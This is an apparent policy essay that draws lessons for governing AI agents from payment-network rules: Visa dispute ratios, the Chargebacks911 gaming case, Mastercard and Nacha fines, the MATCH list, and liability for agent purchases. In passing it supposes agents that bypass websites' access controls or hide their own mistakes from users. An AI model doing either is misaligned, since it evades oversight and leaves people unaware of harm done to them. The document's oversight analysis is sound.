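Nacha lets banks decide how to monitor their originators. Jeffcoat (2026), in *Is There an Industry Standard for Reviewing Unauthorized Return Rates?*, answers a bank that asked whether to call an originator after 2 unauthorised debits in 2,000 or wait for 1,000. The threshold for 2,000 debits is 10 unauthorised ones. Jeffcoat describes the bank's duty as "outcome-based, not method-based". Such a rule suits AI agents in one respect, because methods for controlling them change quickly and a rule that prescribed one would soon be out of date.

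### How merchants game the ratio

A merchant can lower its dispute ratio by cheating fewer customers or by making more sales. In April 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and the state of Florida sued Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants contest disputes, for allegedly adding fake sales to lower clients' ratios. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Statutory Relief* (2023), from 2013 to 2019 the company used prepaid gift cards to run tiny purchases, some for $1.95, through clients' accounts. It allegedly sold over four million of these transactions to more than 30 merchants and took in more than $6 million.

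A merchant with *d* disputes and *n* sales needs about *d/t − n* extra transactions to reach a target ratio *t*. The complaint quotes an email in which the chief executive told a client that it needed 6,775 extra transactions to reach 2.75%. The shop with 3,200 reports on 200,000 sales would need 13,334 to get below 1.5%. Chargebacks911 typically charged $1 to $2 per transaction, so the shop would pay between about $13,000 and $27,000, compared with a Visa fee of $25,600. A merchant that also fears losing its account has more reason to buy the transactions.

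Merchants can also hide a high dispute rate by splitting sales between accounts. The FTC alleged that Chargebacks911 contested disputes for the seller AH Media and a related company on more than 400 merchant accounts, registered by nearly 100 corporate entities. AH Media's combined dispute rate over two years was above 6%. Visa normally identifies a merchant by its acquirer and the fixed part of the name on customers' statements, so one business can appear as several. Visa can also group accounts or entities, as the payment company Solidgate notes, but it first has to discover that they are connected.

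Some methods of lowering the ratio are legitimate. Visa leaves out disputes that a merchant settles through its pre-dispute tools, which refund the buyer automatically. *payabl. and Visa launch dispute resolution tool for merchants* (Albu, 2026) reports that one payment firm promotes these tools as a way to lower dispute ratios. The rule rewards merchants for refunding buyers, which is useful. But a merchant that refunds everyone who complains and keeps the money of everyone who does not notice will look better than it is.

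Chargebacks911 settled, and according to the FTC, the order bars it from using such techniques to help clients evade fraud monitoring and requires $100,000 in civil penalties and $50,000 in legal costs. Finextra's *FTC bars Chargebacks911 from working with high risk clients* reports that the company said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing. The evidence in the complaint is nonetheless detailed, and much of it comes from internal emails that a card network could not have demanded from a merchant's supplier.

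### Who would report an agent

Purchases are the easiest case because a user whose agent books the wrong flight has a reason to complain, and the networks' agent tokens and registrations could link the complaint to a provider. But under Visa's present formula, the dispute would count against the airline, even if the airline had done nothing wrong and won the dispute. A shop that receives many purchases from badly designed agents could exceed the 1.5% threshold through no fault of its own. A network would need to sort disputes by cause before it could calculate a fair ratio for agent providers, and issuers would need enough evidence to tell a seller's deception from an agent's mistake.

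For other kinds of conduct, people with a reason to complain often have nowhere to do so. If an agent bypasses a website's access controls, the site's owner may see only an anonymous visitor. Reporting would require a way to identify the agent, a body to receive the report, and an incentive for the owner, like the fee a receiving bank (RDFI) gets.

Some harms have no complainant at all:

- A person whose private data an agent leaks may never find out.
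- A user who tells an agent to post fake reviews is content with the result, and each reader loses too little to investigate.
- An agent may hide its own mistake from the one person placed to notice it.

Card networks can catch one kind of abuse without waiting for complaints. Criminals test stolen or guessed card numbers by attempting many small payments, and Stripe reports that Visa uses a machine learning model to spot these attempts, including those that issuers decline. Visa flags a merchant with at least 300,000 such attempts in a month if they make up 20% or more of its authorisation requests. Visa can do this because every attempt passes through the network. An organisation governing AI agents could use the same approach only for actions that pass through a system it can monitor.

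The denominator would also be easier for an agent provider to inflate than for a merchant. Visa counts settled sales itself, so a merchant can raise the count only by putting real payments through the system. An agent provider keeps its own record of tasks, and a task might be a one-line email or a week of programming. The provider could split a job into hundreds of steps, or have its agents do trivial work for one another, much more cheaply than Chargebacks911 could run payments on gift cards. A count of purchases, or of messages that outside parties receive, would be harder to inflate.

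Visa's ratio also gives a $5 dispute the same weight as a $5,000 one. That is tolerable for shops because their worst sales tend to resemble their ordinary ones. But an agent that usually makes small errors might delete a company's records, and a rate that counts each error as one incident would hide the difference. Severe harms would need to be reported individually, even when the rate is low.

### Rare harms

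Low rates are also hard to measure. Suppose an agent causes some harm with probability *p* on each task, independently of the other tasks. The chance of seeing no incidents in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If there are none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Two hundred clean sales are enough to rule out a rate of 1.5%, the level that concerns Visa. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean tasks, or about 4.7 million tasks if one incident occurs. Card networks handle that many payments in minutes, and pooling reports across providers could produce large samples for agents too. But a pooled rate is an average across agents, so a dangerous agent could go unnoticed.

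The calculation also assumes that someone reports every incident. If people report only one in ten, the requirement rises to 30 million tasks. It also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way when they meet the same trigger. Three million tasks without an incident are therefore little evidence of how the model would respond to a trigger that none of them contained.

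Updates make the problem worse, because each one may restart the count of tasks completed without an incident. A provider whose agents complete 100,000 tasks a day would need 30 days without an incident to reach three million. If people report only one incident in ten, it would need 300 days without a reported incident. A provider that updates its model every few weeks would not reach either total if each update restarts the count.

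## Fines, appeals and expulsion

When a payment network finds that a business has broken its rules, it usually acts first against the bank responsible for that business. It can warn, fine or suspend the bank. The bank can close the business's account, and in the card system it must often report the closure to a list that other acquiring banks check. The maximum fines are high, but Nacha's typical fine is so low that the threat of exclusion probably deters more misconduct than the fines do.

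### Mastercard's schedule and its appeal

Some Mastercard standards, such as its chargeback limits, have their own penalty programmes. The June 2025 edition of Mastercard's rulebook sorts violations of the other standards into three categories. Category A concerns the integrity of the payment system, including how acquirers sign and monitor merchants and protect card data. Category B covers conduct that customers can see, such as failing to identify the shop properly at checkout. Category C covers operational failures, such as submitting transactions late.

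| Violation within 12 months | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Up to $25,000 | Up to $20,000 | Up to $15,000 |
| Second | Up to $50,000 | Up to $30,000 | Up to $25,000 |
| Third | Up to $75,000 | Up to $60,000 | Up to $50,000 |
| Fourth and later, each | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | Up to $75,000 |

Mastercard may depart from this schedule at any time. It can also charge by device or transaction, at up to $2,500 each for a Category A failure in the first 30 days and up to $20,000 each after 90 days. A security fault in 40 shop terminals could cost an acquirer $100,000 in the first month. Charging this way would suit AI agents, because one fault may repeat across thousands of copies of an agent before anyone notices.

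Mastercard may consider how wilful a violation was, and may give the bank time to fix it before imposing a fine. It can also pause assessments later. In July 2026, it did so temporarily in a dispute over vaping products, after receiving more information about the merchants involved (Mastercard, 2026).

A bank that disputes a fine has 30 calendar days to ask Mastercard's Chief Franchise Officer for a review, and may have to pay a $500 fee. The officer can investigate, delegate the case or decline to act, and any recommendation is final. The review is cheap, but Mastercard both imposes the fine and judges the appeal. Only the bank may ask for a review, even if a shop ends up paying the fine.

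Mastercard can also end a bank's participation. Its rules list 14 grounds for doing so immediately and without notice, from insolvency to a belief that keeping the bank would harm Mastercard's reputation. The bank must then cancel its cards, tell its merchants, and help those that want to keep accepting Mastercard move to another acquirer. Mastercard may extend the licence while this happens, so that customers don't suddenly lose service.

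### Nacha's three classes of violation

A Nacha case starts when a bank, or Nacha itself, reports a violation. The accused bank has ten banking days to dispute the report or to set a date for fixing the problem. A first violation normally brings only a warning letter. Cone describes three classes for what may follow:

- **Class 1:** the same party repeats the violation within a year. The maximum fine is $1,000 for the first recurrence, $2,500 for the second and $5,000 for the third.
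- **Class 2:** the bank commits a serious procedural failure, such as ignoring an official notice. The maximum is $100,000 a month until the bank resolves it.
- **Class 3:** a Class 2 violation lasts three months, or the violation is egregious, meaning wilful or reckless and involving at least 500 payments or $500,000. The maximum is $500,000 a month, and the originator may lose its right to send payments.

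Nacha's staff recommend fines, but the ACH Rules Enforcement Panel decides whether to impose them. Nacha (2020) describes a panel of seven members and seven alternates, drawn from banks and credit unions of different sizes, ACH operators and payments associations. Unlike Mastercard's appeal process, this system separates those who bring a case from those who decide it, but panel members may hesitate to set fines that their own institutions could face later.

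PaymentsFirst (2026) publishes real Nacha cases with the names changed. In one, five originators at "Best Bank" sent more than 700 debits that came back as unauthorised. The bank replied that customers had agreed to the charges and then failed to cancel after a 30-day free trial, and that all five originators used the same payment processor, whose software was misconfigured. Nacha rejected the defence because the originators had kept sending debits after the first returns. The panel treated the case as five Class 2 violations and imposed a collective fine of $30,000, less than $43 per debit. It could have imposed up to $500,000 for a single month.

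Best Bank also dropped all five originators, which may well have hurt them more than the fine hurt the bank. AI agents could easily produce a similar case, in which several providers build on the same faulty model and each denies doing anything wrong.

In the other case, an originator called "We Loan to You" sent several hundred debits to invalid accounts through "Messick Bank" because of corrupted data. The panel fined the bank $10,000, partly because the bank had broken the rules before. The originator said it had fixed the fault, but several dozen more bad debits followed over the next two months, and the panel imposed a $30,000 fine. There were fewer bad debits the second time, so the panel seems to have raised the fine more because the repair failed than because of the size of the error. This approach is sensible for agents too, since a provider's first explanation of a fault may be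 wrong.

### Fines in practice

Nacha's yearly totals show how far actual fines fall below the maximum. The table draws on Nacha's 2023, 2024 and 2025 *ACH Rules Compliance Snapshots*, and the averages are calculated by simple division.

| Year | Violations reported | Cases the panel decided | Fines | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 549 | 172 | 172 | $186,250 | $1,083 |
| 2024 | 794 | 131 | 145 | $361,250 | $2,491 |
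| 2025 | 700 | 224 | 242 | $750,750 | $3,102 |

The total amount fined quadrupled in two years, mainly because the average fine nearly tripled. The 2025 total was still about two cents per thousand ACH payments. Some violations continued and were fined monthly, and the 2025 count includes each of those fines, so the average amount fined per violation was somewhat higher than the average fine of $3,102.

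Most fines go to small institutions, which received 174 of the 242 in 2025. Large institutions received 49, although a few dozen banks originate most commercial ACH volume. This gap doesn't prove bias, since small institutions are far more numerous and may have weaker compliance departments. But the fines provide little evidence of whether Nacha can discipline its most important members, and a rulebook for AI agents would depend heavily on disciplining a few very large providers.

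Low fines could mean that warnings work. Nacha's senior director of compliance, Lorie Nash, says that a bank usually fixes the problem once Nacha contacts it. Of almost 1,400 cases her department processed between January 2019 and June 2020, only 257 went to the panel. But the figures cover only reported violations, so they don't show whether banks follow the rules or rarely complain about each other.

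### The list of terminated merchants

Mastercard's MATCH system lists merchants whose acquirers have ended their accounts for cause. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires every acquirer with merchants to report to the list and to check it before signing a new merchant. An acquirer normally has five calendar days to add a merchant after deciding to drop it. The acquirer must also list a merchant that ends the relationship itself while grounds for listing exist.

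The grounds for listing a merchant include excessive chargebacks or fraud, illegal sales, secretly processing payments for another business, and breaches of card data security rules. Some grounds do not imply misconduct by the person or business listed. An acquirer can list a merchant for insolvency, and another code marks accounts that a thief opened in someone else's name. Mastercard warns that the person whose name was used may not know about the account.

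A listing expires automatically after five years. The rules still allow an acquirer to accept a listed merchant, but many will presumably refuse because they would be responsible for a business that another acquirer had dropped.

A merchant that wants to contest a listing must write to the acquirer that made it, which has 30 days to respond. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, calls the grounds for removal extremely limited. Mastercard may remove a merchant if the acquirer reports that it made the listing in error, or if a merchant listed for weak data security now complies with the standard. If the acquirer won't help in a data security case, the merchant can apply directly to Mastercard with a certificate from an approved forensic examiner. The rules give no similar route to a merchant that disputes the facts, and a merchant listed for chargebacks stays on the list even if it has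 solved the problem.

The ability to list merchants gives acquirers considerable power over them. Mastercard forbids acquirers to threaten a listing to collect debts over minor matters, and it may fine an acquirer that does so or that enters false data and fails to correct it. Because Mastercard may also fine an acquirer for failing to list a merchant when it should, an acquirer in doubt has a reason to list. The merchant has no independent body to turn to.

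### Disputed fines in court

The best-known court challenge concerned Genesco, an American shoe and hat retailer. Between December 2009 and December 2010, intruders ran software on its network that copied customers' card data. In *Genesco, Inc. v. Visa U.S.A., Inc.* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee described how Visa reached its penalty. Trustwave, a forensic firm, reported that Genesco had failed three of the card industry's twelve data security requirements. A Visa employee who reviewed the report disagreed with one of the three findings, but Visa still charged Genesco's two acquirers about $13.3 million. Only $10,000 of this was fines for failing to ensure compliance, and the rest was to reimburse issuers for fraud and other costs.

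The acquirers collected the money from Genesco under their contracts and gave Genesco the right to bring their claims against Visa. Genesco sued in March 2013, arguing that the charges had no factual basis and broke Visa's own rules. The court refused to dismiss its claims under California's unfair competition law. According to ZwillGen's *Allegations that PCI Fines Violate Public Policy Survive Summary Judgement*, whose title misstates the stage of the case, the court reasoned that baseless charges of this size would affect consumers, merchants and other banks. The parties settled in May 2016, and Genesco (2016) recorded a pretax gain of $9.0 million. Genesco therefore seems to have recovered much of the money, but no court decided whether Visa's charges were justified.

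Later merchants did worse. The retailer Sally Beauty challenged a Visa assessment of about $14 million as an unenforceable penalty, but a Texas appeals court upheld Visa's programme in 2021. The restaurant and casino company Landry's then lost a similar case in a federal appeals court. Hackers had exposed about 180,000 of its customers' cards, and its acquirer, Chase, had appealed to Visa and Mastercard using arguments that Landry's supplied. Digital Transactions reports that Visa rejected the appeal and added $50,000 for its costs, while Mastercard cut its assessment by about $3 million. Landry's still had to repay Chase about $20 million.

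In *Paymentech, L.L.C. v. Landry's Incorporated*, Judge Duncan (2023) found the assessments enforceable under California and New York law, which allow a commercial contract to fix damages in advance if they are proportionate to the harm the parties could have foreseen, but not if they are a penalty. The assessments passed this test because they compensated issuers for real losses, and the networks had to pay out what they collected, apart from a management fee. The court also upheld the dismissal of Landry's claims against Visa and Mastercard, because Landry's had no contract with either network and so could not sue over the terms of Chase's contracts with them.

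Duncan distinguished a 1908 New York case in which the court refused to enforce a payment to an association that could lose nothing from the breach. A standards body that governs AI agents by contract might face the same objection if it fined an agent provider and kept the money. The fine would be easier to defend if the body paid the money to people the agent had harmed and tied the amount to their likely losses.

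A bank's attempt to pass a fine on to a merchant can also fail. After two attacks on the card systems of a company called Spec's cost millions of dollars, its processor, First Data, withheld the company's card receipts to recover the networks' assessments. On appeal, the court held in *Spec's Family Partners v. First Data Merchant Servs* (Judge Cook, 2019) that Spec's did not owe the money. According to the law firm Orrick (2019), the contract excluded liability for consequential damages (indirect losses), and the court put the assessments in that category. First Data had therefore breached the contract by taking the money. An agent provider could negotiate a similar exclusion, leaving its sponsor to pay fines for the agent's conduct.

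### When a penalty deters

A business deciding whether to break a rule can compare its expected penalty with its gain. The penalty deters a business that reasons this way if

p(F + qV) > G

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* the fine, *q* the chance of exclusion once caught, *V* the value of access to the network, and *G* the gain from the violation.

Suppose a gym keeps collecting $40 debits from people who have cancelled their membership, and the network fines violators but never excludes them. Nacha's average fine is about $3,100, so the gym profits after 78 debits even if it is certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught is only 10%, the expected fine is $310, and the gym can expect to profit after eight debits. Refunds to members who complain would reduce the gain.

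Suppose that access to ACH is worth $1 million to the gym, and that the gym faces a 5% chance of exclusion if caught. The expected penalty becomes 0.1 × ($3,100 + 0.05 × $1,000,000), or $5,310, of which $5,000 comes from the risk of exclusion. A fine of $100,000, the Class 2 maximum for one month, would raise the expected penalty to $15,000, so fines could matter more if the panel set them closer to the maximum.

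Even these figures may overstate the effect on the gym, because Nacha fines the bank, which may be unable to pass the fine on.

Agent providers would more often break a rule to save money by skipping a test or releasing a product early than because they want their agents to cause harm. If skipping a test saves a provider $2 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, *F* + *qV* must exceed $20 million to deter it. With a $100,000 fine and access worth $40 million, the chance of exclusion would have to be about 50%. A network would probably hesitate to exclude so large a customer, because it would also lose the provider's business. The threat of exclusion is therefore least credible against the providers with the most to lose from it, and a rulebook would need much larger fines for them.

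### Whom to sanction when an agent misbehaves

A network could sanction the running copy of an agent, the model behind it, the provider or the user. Shutting down one copy, or cancelling its payment token, is the fastest way to stop harm. But the provider can start another copy within seconds, so sanctioning a copy is a safety measure that does little to deter the provider.

A ban on a model covers every copy that shares the same fault, but it also covers providers that had added their own safeguards and caused no harm. If the company that trained the model did not offer the agent, a ban could punish that company for a provider's careless settings. If any small update made a model count as new, the ban would last only until the next release.

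Sanctions on the provider fit the payment model best because the provider, unlike its agents, can sign contracts and pay fines. But expelling a provider could cut off millions of users who rely on its agents for legitimate work. Mastercard requires a terminated acquirer to help its merchants move to another acquirer. A rulebook for agents could similarly require an expelled provider to let users export their instructions and records to a competitor, and could allow a short wind-down period for tasks that are safe to finish.

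Closing the account is often the right sanction for a user who orders fake reviews or tells an agent to evade a website's access controls. The user can then move to another provider unless providers share a list of banned users. Such a list would include many private individuals, who would find it harder than businesses to contest errors. Where EU law applies, Mastercard's data protection rules require acquirers to answer requests to access and correct personal data, and people on the list would need at least that much protection.

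### Returning under a new identity

An excluded agent could come back under another name, because its provider can easily change its label, signing key and web address. Excluded merchants are also tempted to return under new names, so MATCH covers a business's owners as well as the business itself. An acquirer can record up to five principal owners, and the system compares names, addresses, phone numbers, tax numbers and identity documents. It also matches similar spellings, such as "Easy" and "EZ", or "Lee" and "Li". If an acquirer checks a merchant and another acquirer lists that merchant within a year, the system alerts the first acquirer.

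A list of excluded agent providers could use the same fields and add technical ones, such as signing keys and the hosting account. It would still miss a provider that hired strangers to pose as its owners. The Chargebacks911 case, in which one seller operated through many companies, suggests that card networks already face this kind of evasion.

Easy re-entry makes exclusion a weaker deterrent. If the gym can return through a new company for $5,000, exclusion costs it $5,000 instead of $1 million, and the expected penalty in the deterrence condition falls from $5,310 to 0.1 × ($3,100 + 0.05 × $5,000), or about $335. Checking who owns a provider may therefore deter more misconduct than a higher fine would. Such checks would work best against established companies, whose staff, customers and reputation are hard to move. A small operator running a freely available model could start again much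 more cheaply.

### Due process for a provider

An agent can repeat a harmful action thousands of times in the ten banking days that Nacha allows for a reply. A network would therefore need the power to suspend an agent before hearing from its provider. The suspension should expire within days unless the network shows its evidence and a separate decision-maker agrees to extend it, so that an emergency measure does not become an unreviewed punishment.

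The provider should be able to bring its own appeal. Landry's had to argue through Chase, whose interests differed because it could seek repayment from Landry's if Chase lost. The provider should also receive the evidence in time to answer it. Genesco's acquirers asked Visa for information in November 2011, after Visa had decided that the breach qualified for assessments, and Visa supplied only part of it. With agents, the provider would often hold the most important logs, so its right to see the network's evidence should come with a duty to preserve and disclose its own.

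Nacha's panel is a better starting point than Mastercard's internal review. However, an agent panel made up only of rival providers would have an interest in excluding a competitor, and joint exclusion could break antitrust law. Independent members with technical knowledge would reduce that risk. The panel should publish its reasons, with names removed if necessary, so that other providers learn what the rules mean in practice. Exclusion should also end early for a provider that proves it has fixed the fault. MATCH already allows this for data security, where an outside examiner can certify the repair. Certifying that an agent will not repeat a mistake would be much harder.

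## Who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong

Fines from Nacha are rare, but banks decide every day who bears the loss from a disputed payment. Those decisions also regulate conduct, because a shop that expects to pay for fraud has a reason to check its buyers even if no network ever inspects it. In *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems*, Douglass describes the source of these decisions as "a tangled web of public laws and private card network rules". Roughly, public law limits what the customer can lose, and network rules divide the rest among banks and businesses.

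### A chargeback from complaint to arbitration

If a pair of $100 running shoes never arrives, the shopper normally complains to the shop first and then asks the issuer to dispute the charge. The issuer files the dispute under a reason code, such as fraud, goods not received, or goods not as described. The code sets the deadline, often 120 days, and the evidence each side needs.

The issuer usually credits the shopper while the dispute is open. It recovers the $100 from the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer takes the money from the shop, generally with a fee. Complex Systems' *The magic spell that makes banks give you your money back*, a podcast episode on payment disputes, calls this sequence a "contractual liability waterfall". If the shop has gone bankrupt, the acquirer absorbs the loss. Acquirers probably examine the merchants they sign more because of this risk than because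 of any threat of a fine.

The shop can accept the loss or send evidence, such as the courier's proof of delivery. If it sends evidence, the issuer either drops the case or continues to pre-arbitration, where each bank has another chance to concede. If neither does, one of them can ask the network to arbitrate. The network reads the file and makes the losing bank pay the disputed amount plus fees that can reach several hundred dollars. Visa shortens the process for fraud disputes by first checking automatically whether the issuer may file one. An acquirer that objects goes straight to pre-arbitration.

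With fees that high, arbitrating over a $100 pair of shoes rarely makes sense, so most disputes depend on who has to prove what. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* says that the merchant bears the loss in a fraud dispute unless it can produce enough evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment. That is hard when an agent placed the order, although a signed mandate would help. The agent provider has no role in this process, so it pays nothing unless a separate contract makes it liable.

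### The originating bank's warranty

An ACH dispute is quicker and more one-sided. If a gym member gives her bank (the RDFI) a signed statement that she never agreed to a $40 debit, the bank refunds her and sends the debit back. It has about 60 days to do this for a consumer's account, but only two banking days for most business accounts. The gym's bank (the ODFI) has to take the debit back even if the gym has a signed membership form. The gym must then pursue the member for the money outside the ACH network.

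The ODFI has to accept the return because it warrants, for every debit it sends, that the account holder authorised it. If the authorisation form was forged, the ODFI has broken the warranty even if it examined the gym carefully. If the RDFI asks for proof of authorisation, the ODFI must supply it within ten banking days. The RDFI can still claim under the warranty after the return period ends, generally for up to two years for a consumer's account. The ODFI will try to recover the money from the gym, but it bears the loss if the gym has closed.

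A similar warranty would suit AI agents, because a shop could rely on it without knowing how the agent works. The agent's provider would promise every shop that the user had authorised the order, and would pay if that was false, even if the provider had been careful. The warranty would cover orders that exceeded the agent's spending limit. The rulebook's definition of authorisation would determine whether it also covered an order for the wrong shoes within that limit.

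### How liability shifts reward a safeguard

Thieves can copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so copying one code is of little use. But a chip card cost about $2 to make, compared with pennies for a stripe card, and shops had to buy new terminals. Neither card issuers nor shops gained much by switching before the other did.

Card networks dealt with this in the United States through a liability shift that took effect for most shops in October 2015. Cooper and Zywicki, in *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud*, point out that this was private action, with no government mandate. For counterfeit cards, the rule works as follows:

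| | Shop accepts chips | Shop reads only stripes |
|---|---|---|
| **The real card has a chip** | Issuer pays | Acquirer pays, and usually recovers the money from the shop |
| **The real card has only a stripe** | Issuer pays | Issuer pays |

Issuers had borne most of the losses from this fraud, so each chip card they sent out moved some of the risk to shops with old terminals. A shop could move it back by buying a new terminal. The networks did not have to order anyone to upgrade, but some merchants later brought an antitrust suit over how the networks had introduced the shift.

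The equivalent safeguard online is 3-D Secure. Once the issuer has used it to confirm the buyer's identity, the issuer bears the loss from fraud. The shop is usually also protected if it requests the check but the issuer does not support it. This protection covers only fraud, so a shop that never sends the shoes still has to refund the buyer. Agents often fail the 3-D Secure check, and a shop that accepts an agent's order without it normally keeps the risk of fraud.

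### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Many legal scholars argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi developed the idea in his work on accident law, and it fits payments well because many payment losses are preventable.

Consider a provider that could check each basket against the user's instructions before its agent pays. The check costs $0.05 per purchase and cuts wrong purchases from 0.4% to 0.2%, and the average loss from a wrong purchase is $60. The saving per purchase is

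(0.004 − 0.002) × $60 = $0.12

The check costs $0.05 per purchase and prevents an average of $0.12 in losses, so it is worth running. But a provider that bears 30% of losses saves only $0.036 per purchase and will not run it, because doing so would leave it $14,000 worse off over a million purchases. The provider would need to bear about 42% of losses ($0.05 ÷ $0.12) to break even.

Users could check their own baskets instead. If that takes 20 seconds and their time is worth $20 an hour, each purchase costs them about $0.11 to check, more than twice the cost of the provider's check. The shop usually doesn't know what the user wanted, so it can do even less. The provider is therefore the cheapest avoider in this example.

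A rulebook could make the provider bear every loss, or it could copy the chip rule, a liability shift that charges the full loss only to providers that skip the check. Either rule would get an effective check adopted, but the liability shift could also get a useless one adopted. Without the check, expected losses are $0.24 per purchase. A provider that bears every loss would not spend $0.05 on a useless check, because it would still owe the $0.24. If using the check cut the provider's share of losses to 30%, it would buy even a useless one, because its costs would fall from $0.24 to about $0.12, including the check. A liability shift therefore makes sense when the rule-writer already knows which safeguard works, as was the case with chips. Rule-writers seldom know this for AI agents, so making the provider bear every loss seems the better default.

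However, users who never bear a loss have little reason to write clear instructions, and some will claim the agent made a mistake when they have simply changed their minds.

### Levitin's objection

Levitin (2011) argues in *Private Disordering* that card networks often do not follow the cheapest-avoider principle. He argues that the most powerful party in a card system sets the loss rules, and that losses often fall on the most price-inelastic party, the one least likely to leave when its costs rise. That party may be able to do little or nothing to prevent fraud. A small online shop is in roughly this position, since it would lose most of its customers if it refused cards.

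In theory, the parties could negotiate a better rule. Users in the example above could pay the provider $0.05 per purchase to run the check, and everyone would gain. Levitin replies that payment systems have far too many participants for such bargains. He also notes that almost identical systems have different liability rules and security standards in different countries, which suggests that at least some of them are inefficient.

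Competition may not correct this either. Levitin (2015) observes that banks, shops and consumers buy payment security only as part of a bundle of features. People choosing an AI agent will probably likewise compare what the agents can do and seldom read who pays for an agent's mistakes.

The law review article *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* takes a more favourable view of private rules. It argues that it is "highly unlikely" that any one party can prevent losses most cheaply, because prevention takes coordination along the whole chain of card use. Someone has to define each party's responsibilities, and the article argues that a public body probably lacks the information to do this better than private parties. This is persuasive for stolen card data, which a shop, a processor or a bank might expose, but less so for an agent that misreads an instruction, because the provider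 has far more control over that than anyone else. Levitin's concern seems more serious for agents, since large providers can write their own terms for users and small shops.

### Three ways an agent's purchase can go wrong

In the United States, the user's rights depend on how the agent pays. Regulation E, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards, ACH debits and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Complex Systems describes it as covering "almost every technology which exists and many which don't yet". Regulation Z, under the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a customer's liability for unauthorised payments is usually limited to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, if the customer gives adequate notice. The networks' zero-liability rules often reduce both limits to zero.

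If a thief uses stolen card details to buy shoes, the payment is unauthorised under both regulations. The issuer refunds the user, except for any amount the user must bear within the limits, and can usually charge the loss back to the shop unless 3-D Secure shifted it to the issuer. The result should be similar if the thief stole the details from the agent provider, because the user gave the thief no authority.

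If a user sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $160 by debit card, the user will probably bear the loss. Goodwin explains that Regulation E presumes a transfer is authorised once the consumer has given an agent the credentials, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The user can stop further payments by telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission.

Regulation Z treats a credit card purchase as authorized if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when the user's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that it may act for the user. A shop that sees a valid card and the user's address has no reason to suspect a $100 limit, so Goodwin thinks the standard arguably covers the $160 purchase. A mandate could change that, because a shop that has received a signed $100 limit has little reason to believe that the agent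 may spend $160.

An agent can obey its limits and still buy the wrong thing, such as $95 trail shoes for a user who wanted shoes for running on roads. This is a misauthorised purchase, and the user's best hope is that the shop accepts returns. With a credit card, the user can also dispute goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some users to file such disputes when they simply regret a purchase, and notes that in practice the merchant bears the loss if they succeed. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, although network rules allow some disputes over goods.

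| Case | Credit card | Debit card | Claim against the agent provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | User loses at most $50; the issuer or shop bears the rest | User usually loses at most $500; the issuer or shop bears the rest | Only if the provider was at fault or its contract covers the theft |
| Agent spends $160 against a $100 limit | Probably the user, or the shop if a dispute over the goods succeeds | Probably the user | Breach of contract or exceeding authority |
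| Agent buys the wrong shoes for $95 | The user, or the shop if a dispute over the goods succeeds | Usually the user | Possible, but weaker |

Business users have less protection. For commercial payment orders, Goodwin points to Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in some form. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it.

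The claim against the provider falls under contract and agency law. A human assistant who overspent would owe the employer the difference, but software cannot owe anyone money. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply agency principles to autonomous AI systems. Goodwin expects the answer to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Few people will litigate these questions over $60, so a provider's real share of losses may be well below the 30% in the example above, which would give it even less reason to run the check.

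### How banks have responded

Banks have mostly tried to avoid bearing the loss when an AI agent's payment goes wrong. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (November 2026) reported that major US banks were changing their terms to make customers fully liable for incorrect transfers by AI assistants. Banks were also telling customers that they would bear the loss if someone hacked the agent, according to Collins (2026) in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citibank's terms treat everything an outside agent does with the customer's permission as the customer's own act, according to Song (2026) on the South Korean news site Wikitree.

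Those terms may not always be enforceable. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers waive its protections by contract, and a customer who gives an agent access has not given access to a thief who takes it over. But a customer who believes the terms may never file a claim. This fits Levitin's account fairly well, since an ordinary customer can't prevent an attack on the provider's systems and has no say in the bank's terms.

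Other banks have restricted agents. Bank of America is limiting their access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card numbers that customers have given them. These restrictions are understandable, but they penalise careful providers along with careless ones.

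At a conference that November, a New York enforcement attorney proposed instead that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026). This rule would assign the loss in the second case to the same party as the cheapest-avoider principle does. It would not determine who bears the loss in the third case, in which the agent followed its instructions as written.

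### American Express's protection for agent purchases

American Express has gone further than the banks. In April 2026 American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which it called an industry-first commitment to stand behind purchases by registered agents. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are as follows:

- The protection applies to US credit cards that American Express itself issues.
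- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- The agent must have sent American Express the user's purchase intent, which the user must have authenticated.
- Eligible errors include purchases that deviate from that intent.
- The user must first start a return with the merchant, where possible.
- Eligible charges include the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error.
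- American Express may reject a claim if it is fraudulent, or if the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, as with "best" or "really nice".
- It may change the terms, or suspend or limit agent purchases, at any time.

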